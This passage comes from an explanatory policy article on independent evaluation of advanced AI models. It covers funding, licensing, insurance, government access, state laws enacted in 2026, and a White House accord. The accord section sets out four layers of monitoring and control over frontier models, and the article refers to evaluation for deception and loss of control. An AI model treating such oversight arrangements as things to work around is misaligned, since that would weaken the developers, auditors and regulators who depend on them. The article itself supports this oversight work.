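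The proposal would also let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient if a developer refused to provide information, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. This would prevent a developer from passing by withholding the worst evidence.

American drug companies have paid for the government's review of their products in a similar way since 1992. Voluntary funding arrangements are less secure. For example, Meta uses an irrevocable trust to fund the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. It initially committed $130 million for six years, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

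A compulsory fund therefore needs a law, an administrator, a body to approve evaluators and another to certify their staff, and many of these do not exist. Whoever runs the fund would have great power over a small profession, and evaluators might try to please the administrator instead of the developers. Kalkar and colleagues, who propose the fund, work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, some of which could gain work from it. Still, the fund is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat, where those being audited chose and paid their auditors.

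#### Licences and insurance

Licensing is meant to keep out incompetent evaluators and punish bad ones. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for setting up bodies modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection organisations before the first AI disaster. TÜV's history goes back to dangerous steam boilers, and boiler inspectors can measure pressure and know roughly how much a boiler can stand. AI evaluators have no equivalent measurements or known limits for deception or loss of control, so a licence could certify their qualifications and procedures but not that their methods work.

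Licensing also does little to prevent lenient evaluations if developers choose among the licensed firms. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has its own reason to assess the developer carefully.

This works best for moderate, fairly frequent losses. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but an insurer with only $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would have far too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes, which most concern organisations such as METR. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, and no obvious reason to publish what they learn. A state guarantee could cover the largest losses, but then the insurer wouldn't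 be risking its own money on them.

#### Governments and outside researchers

Government evaluators do not need developers' fees, and a law can give them access that no private organisation could demand. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission access models through their programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would extend this power to cover a model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It argued that spelling out these powers would prevent long legal battles.

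Governments have interests of their own, as the US evaluation of DeepSeek's models showed. Kalkar and colleagues add that changes of government, budget cuts and salary caps can weaken a public body. Salary caps are a serious problem when the same experts could work for an AI developer.

Outside researchers who use public versions of a model have the fewest ties to developers but the least protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where experts called for legal protection for such work. Protection would reduce researchers' fear of being sued or losing their accounts, but the law would have to distinguish a researcher who tests a safeguard from a criminal who wants to break it.

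A US federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further and make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would protect honest evaluators from angry developers, but it could also prevent people harmed after relying on a careless evaluator's report from suing.

### What current laws require

In Europe, the main requirement for independent evaluation comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The code also calls for evaluators to have appropriate access, but only in general terms, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about whether a week of API access is enough.

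American states have passed several laws on independent evaluation in 2026, and more are under discussion.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Lets evaluators apply for official recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
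| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Tests a scheme with up to five approved evaluators |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April | Orders a study of licensed evaluators |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July | Would require licensed evaluators to assess the largest developers twice a year |

Of the enacted laws, only the one in Illinois requires developers to be audited. Developers must "annually retain a third party" for the audit, so they hire their own auditors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Hardly anyone would qualify if an ordinary audit fee counted as financial dependence, so the rule presumably covers shareholdings and other business with the developer. It would then not cover the auditor's hope of being hired again.

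The Illinois audit is also fairly narrow. Developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have complied with the law, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak plan. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the law has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, which should make such a pass easier for outsiders to interpret.

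California's SB 813 lets organisations gain recognition as evaluators by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but no developer has to use them. A state agency will convene working groups to decide on standards, so the practical meaning of independence is not yet settled. AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling an AI audit without registering. AI Frontiers described SB 813 as having failed in this session, but later accounts by Kalkar and colleagues and the Transparency Coalition list it as law.

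In Connecticut, approval from one of the state's chosen evaluators can help developers in court, which gives them a reason to volunteer for evaluation. The legal benefit also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them. Developers can choose among five evaluators, so the state will need to watch whether they all go to the one that approves the most systems.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over the most advanced models. The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's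 board receives all their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the day's terms similarly.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the promise of outside audits but objects that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or limit the work to areas where it expected no trouble. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have their work independently reviewed.

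Desai's company sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could shut out some of its competitors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor acknowledges the same interest and argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Despite this commercial motive, their objection is easy to check against the accord. Its four layers call for an independent auditor without defining one, so an evaluator that needs the developer's written approval to publish anything might still qualify.

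The board committee is a partial safeguard because it can hear from auditors directly. But its members owe their first duty to the company, and a report that reaches only them does not help customers or regulators decide what to believe. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and if those standards define independence, the companies will have written the definition for their own evaluators.
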